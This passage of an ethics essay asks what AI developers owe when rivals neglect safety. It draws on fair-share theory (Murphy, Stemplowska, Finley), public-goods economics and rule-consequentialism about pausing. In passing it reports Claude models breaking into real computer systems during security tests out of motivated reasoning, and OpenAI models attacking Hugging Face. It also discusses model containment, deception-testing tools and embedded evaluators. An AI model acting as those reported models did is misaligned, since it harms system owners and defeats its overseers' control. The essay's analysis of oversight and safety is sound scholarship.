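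This answer makes Murphy's view more demanding than it first appears. Suppose that under full compliance each farmer would have owed ten loads' worth of effort to the flood bank and 15 to repairing the village school. The cap is then 25. If five farmers do no work, each of the others may have to bring 20 loads of clay and put only five loads' worth of effort into the school. They finish the bank within Murphy's cap, but the school has to wait. *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024), a partial defence of Murphy, concludes that fair shares can ground duties to third parties as extensive as, or more extensive than, a duty to take up the slack. It also argues that Murphy gives an account of where such duties end, which defenders of slack-taking tend to leave out.

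### The case for taking up the slack

The best argument against Murphy's view comes from the philosopher Anja Karnein. She distinguishes what people owe to those in need from their relationship with others who share the duty, which Murphy combines. Jane has a real grievance against John, but that is no reason to let the child drown, because the child has done nothing to her. According to Aaron Finley's *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Karnein would count the unfairness against those who failed to contribute, for example in deciding how much compensation they owe.

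Stemplowska reaches the same conclusion from the idea of an unreasonable burden. When people are in dire need, she argues, the only defence against a duty to help is that helping would be too great a burden. Saving a second child is no more tiring when John is too lazy to help than when he is too ill, so if the burden is reasonable when he is ill, it is also reasonable when he is lazy. She would solve the problem first and divide the burden fairly only as far as solving it allows.

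She limits this argument to dire need. She doubts that academics have a duty to mark extra exams when others in their department don't mark theirs, or that parents have a duty to do extra tidying after a primary school event when other parents don't help. She admits that these are assertions rather than arguments, but they seem right, and they limit what developers owe each other. A developer might have to make up for missing research that could prevent a pandemic, but not for a rival's failure to help organise an industry conference.

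Stemplowska's main example is refugee protection. In 2018 the United Nations reported that developing regions hosted 85% of the refugees under the mandate of its refugee agency. She adapts a case from the philosopher Matthias Hoesch in which a state called Fair takes in its share of refugees and a state called Slacker takes few or none. Hoesch would require Fair to admit refugees who reach its border and have nowhere safe to go, however many it has already taken. But once Fair has done its share, he would let it use border policies to keep further refugees from arriving.

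Stemplowska compares this with a lake with ten drowning people and ten zones, each with its own rescuer. Every rescuer must save whoever reaches their zone. One rescuer saves one person, then fences off the zone, knowing that the other nine rescuers won't help. She finds this clearly unacceptable, though she allows that Hoesch may have been thinking only of refugees who are already safe and want to move. A developer could similarly fix the dangerous flaws that outsiders report to it in software everyone uses, and then, having done its share, close the reporting channel so that it hears of no more.

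Climate policy and fishing, which Miller lists among the real examples of the problem, show that taking up the slack is easier in some cases than in others. When some countries fail to cut their emissions, an extra tonne cut by another country does about as much good as a tonne cut by a defector would have, as long as factories don't move abroad. Anne Schwenkenbecher has accordingly argued for taking up the slack on emissions. Under fishing quotas, however, a defector may catch the fish that another country leaves in the sea. For an AI developer, funding published safety research is more like cutting emissions, but withholding a product may be more like leaving fish in the sea, since the customers can go to a careless rival.

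### How far the duty goes

A duty to take up the slack has limits. Finley doesn't quantify them, but he lists four considerations: what a rescuer is able to do, how much help people need, how much burden the rescuer can reasonably bear, and how much others can be expected to do. He illustrates ability with a case in which three children are drowning. A strong swimmer could easily save two of them, and a weaker one could easily save one. The strong swimmer does nothing. The weaker one saves two with tremendous effort, and the third child drowns. Only the strong swimmer has wronged that child, because nobody has a duty to do what they can't. But if the weaker swimmer had stopped after saving one, both swimmers would have wronged the two children left in the water.

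The fourth item on Finley's list is ambiguous because "expected" has two senses. The strong swimmer ought to save two children, but everyone predicts that he will save none. Finley thinks both senses matter, since what the strong swimmer ought to do determines what he is to blame for not doing, while what he will actually do determines how much is left for the weaker swimmer. A developer should therefore base next year's safety budget on realistic predictions about its rivals, and use fair shares to decide whom to blame.

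Cost is harder to deal with, because small costs add up. Noggle describes James Fishkin's version of the problem, in which a person who must save a life whenever doing so costs little will soon have nothing left, because there are millions of lives to save. Letting people give extra weight to their own interests doesn't help much. Noggle supposes that learning the guitar matters a quarter as much to him as his own eyesight, and that lessons would cost $5,000. The same money could cure 2,500 people of trachoma, an infection that causes blindness, at $2 each. To justify the lessons, he would have to count his own interests 10,000 times as heavily as other people's.

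But a fixed cap on a person's total sacrifice is also hard to accept, because it would let someone who has reached the cap walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond to keep her clothes clean. Noggle proposes that people should instead make the welfare of others one of the fundamental projects of their lives. Someone who is serious about restoring an old house doesn't work on it at every opportunity, but if years pass and she never touches it, her friends will stop believing that she cares about it. Similarly, a developer that took safety seriously could turn down some opportunities to do more, particularly after an expensive year, but it could not announce that it had done its share for good and then ignore a serious danger that it could remove for a few thousand dollars.

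Doing more than one's share can also encourage others to do less. L. Jonathan Cohen, who defended fair shares before Murphy did, worried that if everyone knows conscientious people will cover any shortfall, those tempted to hold back will expect their money to make no difference. Finley replies that people who hold back still fail in their duty when somebody else steps in, so they have no excuse. He admits he has no answer if Cohen's point is about psychology.

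For developers, the psychology could matter a lot. Suppose the research programme needs 500 million dollars every year. The fifth developer pays all of it in the first year, and a rival that was about to start paying 100 million decides it no longer needs to. Then 100 million of the developer's money has only replaced the rival's. The developer might do better to promise one extra dollar for every dollar its rivals put in. That gives them a reason to pay, but it leaves the research short of money while they decide. Bargaining like this makes sense for a programme that will run for a decade, but it would be indefensible in the pond case, where the children have minutes to live and John has already gone.

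### What the defectors owe afterwards

If the fifth developer pays all 500 million dollars, its four rivals are still morally at fault. Finley would accuse them of shifting their burdens onto it and of failing the people they should have protected.

Defectors have a clever defence against the charge of burden dumping. Finley imagines six drowning children and three swimmers, each able to save at most three. One swimmer saves three children while the other two, Smith and Jones, do nothing. Jones points out that if she had helped and Smith had not, the first swimmer would still have had to save three. She concludes that she dumped no burden on anyone, and Smith can make the same argument.

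All four rivals could say this to the fifth developer. Suppose it can afford at most 300 million dollars, and that every million spent on research helps. It pays 300 million and the programme is 200 million short. If one or two rivals had each paid their 100 million, the programme would still have needed the full 300 million from the fifth developer. Its bill would have fallen only if a third rival had paid too. Each rival can therefore truthfully say that its own payment would not have reduced the fifth developer's bill.

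Finley answers with a story about a poisoned man whose antidote needs two ingredients, one held by Smith and the other by Jones. If Smith refuses to hand his over while Jones rushes to help and pleads with him, Jones is not to blame for the death, even though her ingredient is useless by itself. If neither is willing, both are to blame. Each person's blame depends on whether they were willing to do their part. A rival that had offered its 100 million and urged the others to pay would therefore have a good defence, but a rival that kept the money and explained afterwards that it would have made no difference to anyone's bill would not.

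Finley lets contributors choose where to help. He considers Italy, which began a naval search and rescue operation after more than 300 people died when a migrant boat sank off Lampedusa in 2013. Italy later asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. If France joins an equally good rescue effort in Bulgaria, Italy's load is no lighter, but Finley thinks Italy no longer has a complaint against France. Similarly, a rival that stays out of the joint programme but spends 100 million dollars on equally valuable safety work of its own has not shifted its burden onto others.

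Stemplowska thinks those who take up others' slack have a claim to compensation. If Slacker forces Fair to take the refugees that Slacker has turned away, she thinks Fair has two such claims, one for having to take up the slack and one for being coerced. But she thinks Fair may not resist if the refugees would otherwise get no protection. She compares this to a car theft that the owner could stop only by shooting a bystander in the leg. The thief wrongs the owner, but the owner must still let the car go.

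Suppose the four defectors persuaded a government to charge the fifth developer for the entire research programme. On Stemplowska's reasoning, the fifth developer would have to pay if the research met a dire need and it could reasonably afford the bill, though it could denounce the defectors and demand its money back. Moen (2022), in *Ideal Theory and Its Fairness Role*, is more sympathetic to limits on what institutions may demand, arguing that they generally may not take from people the basic rights and opportunities they would have in a just society where everyone complied. But he accepts that there are good reasons to relax this limit when somebody has to do what others have left undone, or when compliance is so low that enforcing the limit would do no good.

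A developer that has paid its rivals' share can ask them to repay it, or ask a government to recover the money through a levy. It isn't entitled to recover the money by skimping on its own safety tests, because the people who would bear the extra risk don't owe it anything.

### Fair shares among unequal developers

Both sides of this debate usually assume that everyone knows what a fair share is. In the opening example the share was obvious because five similar companies each owed an equal part of one bill. Real developers differ in size, in how far ahead they are and in how much danger they create. Suppose one of the five earns 5% of the industry's revenue but causes 30% of the risk because its models are unusually easy to misuse. Its share of the 500 million dollar bill is 100 million if the five divide it equally, 25 million if they divide it by revenue and 150 million if they divide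 it by risk. If it pays 100 million, it has paid exactly its share under the equal split, taken up 75 million of slack under the revenue split and paid 50 million too little under the risk split.

The choice of method matters a lot to Murphy, whose cap depends on it. It matters less to Stemplowska because, in her view, if some are defecting, the others must do more than their share, whatever it is. She cites a suggestion by David Owen, who also writes about refugees, that states could treat the result of an impartial process as fair, but she doubts that such a process would work among parties who disagree so widely. She also observes that it is often clear that a state has done less than its share on any reasonable definition. The same is true of a rich developer that contributes nothing.

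A lead also affects how much restraint costs. Suppose that holding a model back for three months costs the fifth developer 50 million dollars in postponed sales if all five wait, but 400 million if it waits alone and its customers leave. Under full compliance, its two precautions would have cost 150 million in total. If the three months of testing were simply a way of helping people, Murphy's cap would let the developer stop after about five weeks, having spent the whole 150 million on the delay and nothing on the shared research. Fair shares would then permit the developer to do less than it would have done if its rivals had complied, because their defection made the same restraint more expensive.

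But Murphy's cap applies only to duties to help, and Miller's argument only to the duty of rescue. If releasing an untested model endangers people, neither gives the developer a reason to cut the testing short. Stemplowska notes that other people's wrongdoing can make duties not to harm more restrictive. Handing a thirsty person a glass of water is normally fine, but someone who has just seen another guest poison it must not pass it on.

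## Which neglected safety work can one developer supply?

A developer that accepts it should make up for some of its rivals' neglect can pay for research that they refused to fund, but it can't hold back a model that they have decided to release. How much one developer can do depends on how everyone's efforts combine to produce safety. Economists have studied this question for public goods such as flood defences, which benefit everyone in an area whether or not they helped to provide them.

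### Three kinds of public good

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways too. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the contributions of *n* people, and X is the amount of the good that everyone gets, then the rules he compared are:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
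- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest contribution
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest contribution

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these rules with a city's defences. If the city wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, the defence is a sum good. If attackers will climb the wall at its lowest point, it is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, it is a best-shot good.

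Suppose each of five developers owes 10 units of effort. Four of them supply only 2, and the fifth supplies its full 10.

| Kind of good | Amount if all five supply 10 | Amount if four supply 2 and the fifth supplies 10 | What the fifth must supply to restore the full amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50 | 18 | 42 |
| Weakest link | 10 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| Best shot | 10 | 10 | 10, which it already supplies |

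Many goods fall between these types. In a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) gave a formula for goods between a sum and a weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The good is a plain sum if every weight is 1, and a weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. With weights of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16, the contributions in the example would produce about 4.4 units, and the fifth developer would add only 0.6 by doubling its effort from 10 to 20.

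### Where AI safety work fits

Inventing an alignment method is close to a best-shot good. If one developer finds a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their users and publishes it, four inferior methods add little. Amodei writes that other companies can adopt technical safety innovations once somebody publishes them. But a published method makes a company's models safer only if the company applies it to them.

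Developers' contributions of testing and incident data roughly add up. Suppose a dangerous failure occurs once in every 10,000 long tasks, and each of five developers checks the records of 2,000 tasks. Each has an 18% chance of seeing the failure in its own records. If all five share what they find, each has a 63% chance of learning about it. If the other four share nothing, one developer can reach the same chance by checking 10,000 records itself, which is five times the work. It would still miss any failures peculiar to its rivals' models.

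Containment, which means keeping dangerous models from escaping or being stolen, comes closest to a weakest-link problem. Anthropic appeals to this idea when it warns that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Taken literally, though, the weakest-link formula implies that a developer could lower its containment to the level of its worst rival without making anybody less safe, and in Varian's model a self-interested party does so.

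Real containment probably isn't so extreme. In the earlier example of independent accidents, when four developers were careless, the fifth's care still lowered the total risk from 22.6% to 19.4%. But the fifth can't pause or guard its rivals' models, so even perfect containment of its own would lower the total only to 18.5%.

The developer may reduce risk more by giving its rivals a safety method they will use. Suppose it publishes a method that cuts a careless developer's risk from 5% to 2%, and two of the four rivals adopt it. The total risk would fall from 19.4% to 14.2%, more than six times the reduction the developer could achieve by perfecting its own containment.

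A developer can also press for rules that would make rivals contain their models. Varian's analysis suggests asking for a negligence rule, under which a party pays if its care fell below a set standard. He recommends this over a law that makes one party compensate the others whenever the system fails, however careful that party was. A party that expects full compensation has little reason to be careful, and a weakest-link good needs everyone's care. Amodei's proposal, which Mowshowitz quotes with approval, is a negligence rule that would hold AI companies responsible for harms they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care".

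### What developers have supplied to one another

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to cooperate with harmful requests, although o3, another OpenAI model, did at least as well as Claude overall. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Each company got tests that it hadn't designed and so couldn't easily have prepared for.

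In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing AI models. One model puts another through simulated conversations, and a third scores the transcripts for deception and other bad behaviour. A rival that had never written such tests could use it immediately. In April 2026 Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic offered up to 100 million dollars in usage credits, and its partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft.

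Developers have also published their own failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed a 30 July report of three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It described the changes it had made and planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a further report, dated 9 October, on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use.

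Such reports let rivals learn from accidents they haven't had, because similar systems tend to fail in similar ways. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that every leading company should act as if the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face had happened to it.

In the same essay, published in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's. Their job is to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

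When Anthropic announced its training delay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether anyone could tell if the delay was "safety-washing", since the company might have reached a natural break between training runs. Outsiders can't tell, but an evaluator with this access inside the company might. Evaluators at Anthropic can vouch only for Anthropic, however, so an agreement on pacing would need evaluators at every company.

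Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also transferring more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. How much this helps anyone outside Anthropic depends on what those employees do, since protecting Anthropic's model weights improves its own containment, whereas publishing an alignment method may help every developer.

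### Have rivals adopted any of it?

Embedded evaluation is the clearest sign of adoption by another developer. In mid-November, about two months after Amodei's commitment, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but it also had the Hugging Face attack to answer for. Amodei also notes that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry.

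A disclosure by OpenAI drew a faster response. By the start of December it had published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for agreeing limits on AI progress. Zarkesh, who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that such figures are some of the most closely guarded information at leading developers, and that OpenAI published them with no assurance that competitors would do the same. On 4 December Anthropic published its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also argues that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Both companies have therefore made some data public, but they don't agree on how to use it.

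Evidence about the rest is weaker. Amodei writes that rivals almost always take more interest in a safety practice once a few job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic, but he has an obvious interest in believing this and gives no figures. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique of the company, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That concession carries some weight because it comes from a critic, but it is tentative and imprecise.

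### Safety methods that speed up AI

A method that makes models safer can also make them more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, showed that people could train an AI system by repeatedly choosing the better of two examples of its behaviour. Developers later used the technique to stop language models from producing abuse, but it also helped turn them into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. The money and attention that followed sped up the race between AI developers.

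Rivals can also respond to a safety gain by taking more risk, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In the example of the published method, two rivals adopted it and cut their risk from 5% to 2%. If the method instead gave them the confidence to release much more powerful models, and their risk rose to 6%, publishing it would raise the total risk from 19.4% to 21.1%.

So a developer needs to ask who will use a method and for what. Warnings and incident reports usually carry less of this risk than training techniques, since rivals mostly learn from them what to avoid, although a detailed report of a flaw can help attackers. If a technique would clearly speed up capabilities, the developer could share it privately with companies that agree to use it for safety, but this would not make the models of companies that refuse any safer.

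### Does supplying safety encourage neglect?

Economics gives some support to Cohen's worry that people hold back when they expect someone else to cover the shortfall. In Varian's model of a sum good, the party that benefits most relative to its costs supplies everything and the others supply nothing. Suppose the fifth developer wants a total of 60 units of shared testing, while each rival wants a total of 40. If the fifth developer supplies nothing, its rivals will supply 40 between them. If it supplies 60, the total already exceeds what they want, so they supply nothing. Its 60 units therefore add only 20 to the total.

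The fifth developer could try to prevent this by announcing that it will supply nothing and waiting for its rivals to act. If they believed the announcement, they would supply their 40 and the fifth developer would save a lot of money, but everyone would be less safe than with 60. Varian finds that, in general, the total is never higher when the parties commit one after the other than when they commit simultaneously, and it can be lower.

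In theory, free-riding should be most common for best-shot goods and least common for weakest-link goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) strongly confirmed this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, where people contributed in turn under each of the three rules. Rivals are therefore most likely to neglect the kind of research that one developer is best placed to do for everyone.

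Rivals' neglect of alignment research may not matter much if they adopt another developer's results, since replacing a poor method with a good one harms nobody. But research can fail, and several attempts are safer than one. If each of five companies' teams has an independent 20% chance of finding a method that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If four of the companies disband their teams and wait for the fifth, that chance falls to 20%. A company would also do harm if it treated a rival's research as a reason to neglect containment of its own models, which nobody else can do for it.

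There is little evidence that developers have reacted in this way. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Google decided in August to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people closer to its lobbying operation, which led to internal concerns about the team's independence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both changes came before Anthropic announced its transfer of more than 100 people, and a reorganisation can have many causes. The changes may show neglect, but they don't show that another company's safety work caused it.

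### Safety research as a reason to stay in the race

Anthropic says one danger of pausing alone is that it could lose its ability to do safety research. It may be right, but almost any AI company could say the same, since nearly all of them do some safety research. Zarkesh thinks the argument also distorts Anthropic's judgement. The company justifies pushing ahead partly by saying it can't trust others to lead, so it has an incentive to think badly of its competitors. Zarkesh still gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for embedding evaluators and moving staff, which required some sacrifice.

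Whether the research justifies staying depends on what else the developer's presence does. In the example, the total risk would be 18.5% if the careful fifth developer had never existed, and 14.2% if it takes part and two rivals adopt its method. Taking part looks clearly better, assuming nobody else would have found the method. But Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If competition from the fifth developer raised the risk from each of the two rivals that ignore its method from 5% to about 7.5%, the benefit would disappear. Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence as well as into improving their safety.

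Amodei's case for slowing down also weakens the argument that safety research justifies pressing on. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too primitive to teach researchers much about alignment, but he describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he's right, a developer that already has such a model can do a lot of valuable research before it trains a stronger one. It may eventually need newer models, because they can fail in new ways, and it needs revenue to pay its researchers. A developer that makes this argument should therefore be able to name the safety work that would stop if it waited, and explain why it couldn't do that work with the models and money it has.

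### Does a safety-focused developer owe more?

Anthropic has unusual expertise in safety, talks about danger more than most of its competitors do, and has a lot of money. Each of these could increase its obligations.

Expertise matters most for best-shot goods. As Varian summarises Hirshleifer's result, it is generally efficient for only those with the lowest costs to contribute. If Anthropic could develop a method for 50 million dollars and a rival would need 200 million, Anthropic should do the work. That doesn't mean it should pay the whole bill, since five companies could each pay 10 million. If the others refuse, Anthropic must either pay five times its fair share or leave the work undone, and 50 million is still a modest price for a method that everyone needs.

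Public claims matter because people act on them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Amodei says many of its recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. A restaurant that advertises a nut-free kitchen owes its customers more care about nuts than one that never mentioned them, although both must serve safe food. Similarly, Anthropic owes the people it attracted the safety work it advertised.

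Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised 81 billion dollars, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The 400 million dollars that the four defectors in the opening example failed to pay is about half of 1% of that. The money isn't profit, and investors expect the company to use it to grow, but with this much it can afford to cover some of the safety work its rivals neglect.

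The objection is that this reasoning penalizes conscientious developers. In Varian's model, the party that cares most about safety already does the work for everybody. If its expertise and honesty about the danger then add to its obligations, a company could owe less by hiring no safety researchers and keeping quiet, which seems backwards. Anthropic's treatment in November offers some support for the objection. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates when it announced its training delay. Investors don't seem to have punished it, because its shares rose on the news, though a single day's trading can't show what restraint costs in the long run.

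The objection succeeds against a duty that grows with a company's virtue, but not against one that grows with its wealth, which would also require more of Google. A rich company without safety expertise can hire some, so its duty should depend on what it could do with reasonable effort, whatever expertise it has chosen to develop. Only duties created by public claims fall mainly on companies that talk about safety, and those companies have already gained recruits and goodwill from their claims.

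Critics can also ask more of a developer without denying that it does better than its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". But if critics spend most of their effort on the one developer that listens to them, its rivals have less reason to start supplying neglected safety work.

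## Must one follow rules that others break?

A developer could ask which rule would be best for every developer to follow, instead of estimating what its own restraint will achieve. People often reason this way about queues and taxes. A good rule doesn't seem to become a bad one because other people break it, though some rules that are excellent when everyone follows them are terrible for one person to follow alone.

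### Rules chosen by their results

Rule-consequentialism turns this way of reasoning into a moral theory. A rule-consequentialist chooses rules by their results and judges acts by those rules, rather than judging each act by its own results as an act-consequentialist does. Breaking a promise can therefore be wrong even when it would do slightly more good than keeping it.

Brad Hooker, one of the theory's main defenders, sets out his version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*. He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the code whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation would have the greatest expected value. Hooker counts the effects of accepting a code beyond the acts it leads to, including the reassurance it can give people about how others will behave and the effort of teaching it to children who start with no moral code. A simple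 code can therefore be better overall than a complicated one that would lead to slightly better acts.

Hooker says "overwhelming majority" because a code designed for universal acceptance can go badly wrong. Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, explains the difficulty with an example from Derek Parfit. If everyone followed a rule never to use violence, nobody would need defending. But in a world with murderers, someone who follows the rule has to stand by while they kill. Parfit called this the ideal world objection.

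A rule that requires pausing can have the same defect. Suppose the rule is to stop all work on stronger models until everyone agrees they are safe. If all five developers follow it, none of them builds a dangerous model. Now suppose four ignore it, their AI agents start breaking into hospital computers, and only the fifth developer's next model could find the security flaws in time. By pausing, the fifth developer leaves the hospitals undefended. Economists make a related point about markets in the theorem of the second best. How often a real pause would do such damage is a question of fact, but a moral theory should give a sensible answer for the cases where it would.

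The obvious remedy is a conditional rule, but if we judge rules only by the results of full compliance, we have no basis for preferring "pause, unless a rival races, in which case keep building carefully" to "pause, unless a rival races, in which case release everything untested". If everyone complied with either rule, no rival would race, so the exception would never apply and the results would be the same. Parfit's own example is a pacifist rule that lets you kill as many people as you can once somebody else is violent.

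Podgorski doubts that a tie-break would help. Hooker would choose whichever of the tied codes is closest to conventional morality, but if conventional morality contained the murderous exception, killing would become a duty. Choosing whichever tied rule works best in the actual situation avoids that problem, but because somebody is always breaking the rules, it turns the theory into act-consequentialism.

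### Testing rules at lower levels of acceptance

Several philosophers have tried to repair the theory by judging rules in worlds where not everyone accepts them. The table compares their proposals using an example in which five developers consider two rules. Any developer that doesn't accept the rule being judged races without safeguards. The figures are invented and measure how good the outcome is for everyone, not just for the companies.

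| Number of developers that accept the rule | Five | Four | Three | Two | One | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pause | 100 | 60 | 10 | −40 | −80 | 10 |
| Pause if enough others do, otherwise build carefully | 70 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 41 |

The conditional rule does worse than always pausing when most developers accept it, because they lose time checking on one another and waiting for somebody to go first. At full acceptance, the result is 70 under the conditional rule and 100 under always pausing. The conditional rule does much better when only one developer accepts it, because that developer is still there to help limit the damage. If the fifth developer is alone, the result is 20 if it follows the conditional rule and −80 if it always pauses.

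Hooker suggests testing moral codes on the assumption that about 90% of people accept them. He admits that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, but wants it close enough to 100% to keep the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society, and low enough to leave room for rules about people who reject them. A code that everyone accepted would contain no rules about punishment, since teaching them takes effort and nobody would ever need them. For the same reason, a code for perfectly compliant developers would have no inspections or protection for whistle-blowers, whereas one tested at 90% acceptance would include both.

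It doesn't help the fifth developer, because always pausing also wins, by 60 to 45, when only four of the five developers accept it. Hooker's 90% also refers to people, not companies, so the heads of all five companies could be among the other 10%. Podgorski illustrates this with a rule requiring the wealthiest tenth of people to give half their income to charity. At 90% acceptance, the rule could raise a fortune, or nothing if the tenth who reject it are the rich.

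Holly Smith has proposed, without finally endorsing the idea, that we compare rules by their scores, taking each rule at the level of acceptance where it scores highest. The fifth developer would again have to pause, because pausing scores at most 100 and the conditional rule at most 70.

Michael Ridge's variable-rate version uses the average across all levels, and the conditional rule wins by 41 to 10. So the fifth developer should keep building carefully, which is the sensible answer. Hooker and Fletcher's reply to Ridge, *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, compares the two approaches, especially how much each requires people to do for others.

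But Ridge's version gives the sensible answer here only because of the numbers in the other columns. Suppose a pause by all five developers turns out to be worth 400 instead of 100. The average for always pausing rises to 70, and the fifth developer must now pause, with a result of −80. Its own situation is the same as before, and it has learned only that a pause by all five, which its rivals will not join, would have been better than it thought.

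Parfit himself proposed following the rules that have the best results at every level of acceptance. In the table, no rule qualifies, because always pausing is better when four or five developers accept the rule and the conditional rule is better when three or fewer do. The fifth developer would therefore get no instruction. Podgorski sees no reason to expect that any set of rules would usually be best at every level.

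### The rule about preventing disaster

Hooker's further defence is that the best code would include a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even when they have to break other rules to do it. Under that rule, the fifth developer could stop pausing, because the difference between −80 and 20 is presumably large enough to count as a disaster.

Even with this exception, Hooker's theory differs from act-consequentialism. An act-consequentialist developer would abandon its pause if building carefully were even slightly better than pausing alone. Hooker's developer would have to keep pausing unless very much more were at stake. The rule can also require restraint. A developer that had promised its customers a new model by June would have to break that promise if the release might cause a catastrophe.

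The rule is vague about what counts as a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says the answer may depend on which other rule is at stake, so justifying harm to innocent people might take a worse disaster than justifying a lie. That vagueness is risky when the company applying the rule loses money by holding back. On Hooker's view, Anthropic's case against pausing while others continue succeeds only if the pause would make the world *much* less safe, and a fall in its own market share wouldn't count.

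### Podgorski's case against the repairs

Podgorski thinks all these repairs rest on a wrong diagnosis. In his view, the trouble comes from judging rules in worlds that the person deciding can't bring about, whether or not those worlds are perfect. The repairs' inventors assume it comes from judging rules in worlds that are too good.

He shows this with imaginary devices that he calls utility landmines. When triggered, a goodmine produces endless happiness and a badmine destroys the universe. Suppose a goodmine will go off if 90% of people accept the rule "do a jumping jack at noon every day", and a badmine will go off if fewer accept it and somebody does a jumping jack at noon anyway. Because hardly anyone accepts the rule, a person who follows it will destroy the universe. Yet Hooker's theory appears to require following it, because no other rule could do as well at 90% acceptance.

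The rule about preventing disaster does not help, because Podgorski can stipulate that the goodmine responds only to people who accept the jumping-jack rule without exceptions. Any code that makes an exception for disasters then fails to trigger the goodmine and scores worse. He can build similar cases against Smith and Ridge by having the goodmine respond to other levels of acceptance. He can also build one against Parfit by placing goodmines for incompatible rules at different levels, so that no rule is best at all of them.

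A rule-consequentialist could avoid this problem by rejecting a rule whenever this person's following it in these circumstances would have bad results. But if the theory judges rules by the results of complying with them, there is always an amended rule, "do as before, except here, where you should do whatever has the best results", whose results are at least as good at every level of compliance and better at one. The theory then requires the same acts as act-consequentialism.

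Hooker could answer that there are no utility landmines and that moral rules only have to suit the world people live in. Podgorski replies that the landmines exaggerate ordinary facts. Universal pacifism is a kind of goodmine, since its greatest benefits arrive only when everybody joins in. The extra 300 units in Ridge's case had the same effect without a fantastical device. So Podgorski seems right that the great value of a universal pause can't settle what a developer should do when there won't be one.

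Nearly all act-consequentialists accept that people should normally decide by following rules, because they lack information, miscalculate in their own favour and need to be able to trust one another. A company that profits from one answer is especially likely to miscalculate. So it can have good reason to commit in advance to a simple public rule about pausing, provided the rule would have tolerable results even if its rivals don't join in.

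### Regan's advice to find willing partners

Donald Regan offered a different solution in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). In his main example, two people, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither pushes, and 0 if only one pushes. If neither pushes, each has done the best thing possible given what the other did, since pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0. Both have therefore satisfied act-consequentialism, even though they could have achieved 10 by both pushing.

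Whiff and Poof want the same thing, unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma. Their mistake is to treat each other's behaviour as fixed. Regan's principle of cooperative utilitarianism is that each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results possible, given what the non-cooperators will do. So each should be willing to cooperate, find out who else is willing, and then do their part in the best plan for that group. If Poof is willing, both should push, but if Poof will refuse whatever happens, Whiff should not.

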